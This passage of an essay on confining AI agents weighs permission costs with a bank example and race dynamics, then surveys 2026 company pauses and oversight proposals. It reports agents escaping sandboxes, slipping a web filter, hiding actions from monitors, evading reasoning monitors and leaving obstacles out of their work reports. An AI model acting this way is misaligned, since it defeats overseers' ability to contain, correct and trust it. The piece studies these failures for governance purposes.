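| Browse the whole internet | $50,000 | 3% | $300,000 |

A permission is worth granting if its benefit exceeds the added chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure. Based on these figures, the bank grants the first four permissions and refuses the last. It then accepts a 2.8 percent chance of a serious failure each year, or about 25 percent over ten years. If 100 banks made the same reasonable choice, about three would have a serious failure each year.

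Now suppose each failure also costs the bank's customers $10 million, which the bank doesn't have to repay. Installing repairs without approval now has an expected cost of $400,000 a year to the bank and its customers combined, for a benefit of $250,000. The bank still grants the permission, because it pays only $200,000 of that cost. If a law makes it compensate its customers, it refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation ends a race in this way.

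A competitor can reverse the decision again. Suppose two banks each bear the full $400,000, and a bank that installs repairs automatically takes $300,000 a year of business from one that doesn't. Compared with the case where both refrain:

- If only one bank grants the permission, it gains $150,000 (250,000 + 300,000 − 400,000), and the other loses $300,000.
- If both grant it, neither takes any business from the other, and each loses $150,000.

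Each bank does better by granting the permission, whatever its rival does, so both grant it and end up worse off than if neither had. The pressure Gwern describes is strong enough here that both banks open the box even though neither wanted to. A rule that applied to both banks would solve the problem, and so would an agreement if each bank could check that the other was keeping it.

The banks could also look for a better box. Suppose a bank lets the model install repairs automatically but keeps the old version ready, so any engineer can restore it in a minute. If this keeps $230,000 of the benefit and cuts the added risk to 0.5 percent, the expected cost falls to $100,000, and the permission is worth granting even if the bank bears full liability. The bank then doesn't have to choose between safety and keeping up with its rival.

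This arithmetic leaves out two things. First, nobody knows the chance of failure, and an owner under pressure can easily persuade itself that 2 percent is 1 percent. Second, owners can't lose more than they have. If a failure could cost the world $10 billion and the bank is worth $50 million, its shareholders have reason to count only that $50 million. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort if the company had done enormous damage first.

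### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the company "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The company delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

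OpenAI's changes to its boxes were more substantial than the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed shared services that agents might exploit, tightened network restrictions and extended monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the staff on call had let a run continue after an alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says the tighter security caused significant costs and delays.

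The second pause was broader but even shorter. After the agent got past the web filter in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access barred.

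Between the two pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls it the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses advanced requests of this kind, and only selected testers can use its full abilities.

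In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). As Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, a model that exceeds its authority is a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

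Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, about seven weeks later. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, doesn't suggest that the company had solved everything by then. Zvi's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault, though the new models may still be better than GPT-6.1 was. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

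OpenAI kept and tightened its restrictions on cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that the company accepts that this will hinder legitimate security research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a company will sell a less useful product for the sake of safety. But the restrictions mainly stop customers from using the models to attack computers, and a model that refuses to help an attacker may still exceed its own instructions. For that risk, OpenAI has a separate system called Control Room, which monitors its models' internal tasks and can stop them.

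Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. On August 31, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In every case the company acted after an incident or a worrying test result, and the halts were short. OpenAI had competitive reasons to hurry. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. GPT-6.2 appeared days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. The restrictions have lasted longer than the halts. By mid-November, OpenAI had kept the new limits on cybersecurity for more than two months, and it had resumed training only after cutting off internet access. Removing that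 access slows research, but customers don't pay for it, so this opening is one of the easier ones to close. OpenAI still sells agents that act on customers' computers.

### Who checks the box?

The companies made these decisions themselves and can reverse them. The debate about oversight is now largely about giving other people a say. One proposal would require a developer to make a safety case, including a case for its containment, before continuing a training run. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Railways and nuclear plants have long used them. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a developer could argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted not to cause one. A developer could support either of the first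 two arguments by keeping the system in a box.

OpenAI's September pause produced some of the evidence that such a case would need. The company set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying fault in February but hadn't released a new version. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of. In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, it reported finding no way for agents to get online that was both easy and hidden from its monitoring. This is a weaker claim than saying the box is closed, because there could still be a difficult route,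 or an easy one that the monitoring would detect.

OpenAI also judged its own evidence, which is why others want outside evaluators inside the companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22. Embedded evaluators can examine confinement directly, but so far only with the company's permission, and a pledge to admit them doesn't give them the power to stop a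 run.

The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is about how companies govern themselves, so any effect on their sandboxes would be indirect. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, mentions a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would have force only if it became law. A duty to be able to switch a system off would also be oversight more than confinement, though it would be valuable when a box fails.

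Illinois law requires some AI developers to undergo audits. These audits will reveal little about confinement if the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan and the plan hardly mentions sandboxes.

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the bank example, this kind of rule changes both rivals' calculations at once.

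The Act covers confinement only in part. The duty to protect a model is mainly about preventing theft of its weights, while the duty to reduce serious risks could extend to agents that escape. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the most serious confinement failure of 2026 may have been outside the Commission's authority.
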